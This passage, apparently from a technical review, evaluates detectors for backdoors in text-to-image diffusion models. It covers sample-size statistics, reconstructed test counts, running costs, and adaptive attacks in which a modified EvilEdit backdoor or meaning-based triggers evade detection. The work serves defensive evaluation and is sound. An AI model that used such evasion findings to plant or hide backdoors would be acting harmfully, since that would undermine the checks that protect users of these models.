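A measured false-positive rate of zero is weak evidence of a low true rate if the test was small. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 25 clean prompts. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 shows that, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 11.3%. It takes about 300 clean prompts without a false alarm to lower this limit to 1%, and about 31,000 to lower it to the 0.0095% in the example above.

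BlackMirror's test seems to have used 50 prompts for each backdoor. Most of its percentages are multiples of 4, because each prompt in a group of 25 counts for four percentage points. The counts below reproduce the published precision, recall and false-positive rates, except for the recall on dog-to-cat, which is misprinted.

| Backdoor | Working triggers caught | False alarms among prompts counted as clean |
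|---|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| VillanDiffusion | 18 of 18 | 9 of 32 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 20 of 22 | 4 of 28 |
| EvilEdit | 18 of 21 | 3 of 29 |
| Personalization | 22 of 23 | 0 of 27 |
| BadT2I, patch | 24 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Total | 176 of 184 | 33 of 216 |

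Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts per backdoor, but that number would fit these percentages only if every count were exactly four times the one shown, which is very unlikely. The results for the eight backdoors in their second test, which have different targets, also fit 50 prompts each.

The average false-positive rate of 15.09% therefore seems to come from 33 false alarms. If the prompts were independent, the true rate could be from about 11% to 21%. The rates in single rows are much less certain. One false alarm in 25 gives a rate of 4%, but the true rate could reasonably be between 1% and 20%.

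Comparing two detectors takes even more prompts. A tester would need nearly 700 clean prompts for each detector to have an 80% chance of telling a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 15%.

The number of backdoors matters as well as the number of prompts. A thousand prompts on one EvilEdit model can measure recall on that model precisely, but the next EvilEdit model may have a trigger that is easier or harder to detect. BlackMirror caught 91% of BadT2I's dog-to-cat triggers and 52% of its motorbike-to-bike triggers, a difference that testing only dog-to-cat prompts would have missed. DAA's main results use two test backdoors per attack, while Liu and Zhang use 120 LoRAs per setting. A tester with limited time would probably learn more from 100 prompts on each of ten backdoors than from 1,000 prompts on one.

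### Test against an attacker who knows the detector

All of the tests above use backdoors that weren't designed to evade the detector. Most of these detectors have public descriptions, and several have public code, so an attacker could study them first. In a fair adaptive test, the attacker sees the method and the fixed threshold before making the backdoor, and the tester measures how often the backdoor works and how often the detector catches it.

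In the adaptive test of DAA described earlier, modifying EvilEdit lowered DAA-S's AUROC by about three points and DAA-I's by about four, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 56%.

Modifying EvilEdit probably hurt the attacker overall in this test. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the false-positive rate is 5%, DAA-S would catch about 45% of working triggers from ordinary EvilEdit and 38% from the modified version. But the modified backdoor works less often, so the share of all triggered prompts that both work and escape detection would fall from about 44% to 35%. A more skilful attacker might keep a higher success rate.

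Li and colleagues, who designed SET, mention adaptive settings in their introduction but report no test against an attacker who knows about SET, so its resistance to one is unknown.

Attackers can also avoid existing detectors by changing the form of the trigger. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (February 2026) reports that four detection tests flagged only 2% to 25.8% of prompts whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed wording.

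### Running cost per prompt

A detector's running time depends mainly on how many denoising steps it needs. The times below come from different graphics cards, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Detector | Seconds per prompt | Hours for 10,000 prompts | Tests from |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DAA-I | 0.32 | 0.9 | DAA |
| DAA-S | 0.41 | 1.1 | DAA |
| NaviT2I | 1.24 | 3.4 | NaviT2I |
| FTT | 3.18 | 8.8 | DAA |
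| CDA | 3.21 | 8.9 | DAA |
| UFID | 23.96 | 66.6 | BlackMirror |
| BlackMirror | 25.48 | 70.8 | BlackMirror |
| UFID, 15 extra pictures | 47.22 | 131.2 | DAA |

The times for FTT and CDA include generating the picture, which the user wanted anyway, so these two detectors add almost no time. The two black-box detectors, UFID and BlackMirror, are slow because they generate several more pictures for every prompt.

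Li and colleagues give no running time for SET. It would need about 30 denoising steps, for five scaling values and one normal run at five steps each, which would take roughly two seconds at the speed of the DAA tests. TokenScanner instead scans each LoRA once, however many prompts follow. The scan takes about 0.4 seconds if the LoRA changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds if it also changes the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model.

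Running time also limits how well people can test a detector. A test with eight backdoors and 2,000 prompts for each would take less than two hours with DAA-S and about 113 hours with BlackMirror. This may be one reason BlackMirror's published test was so small.

Running a fast detector on every prompt, and a slow one only on the prompts the fast one flags, saves time. If DAA-S flagged 10% of prompts and passed them to BlackMirror, the average time per prompt would fall from 25.5 seconds to about 3 seconds. But BlackMirror would not check the triggers that DAA-S missed. DAA-S has an AUROC of 61.26% on BadT2I's object backdoors, so under the same assumption about bell curves, only about 19% of those triggers would reach BlackMirror.
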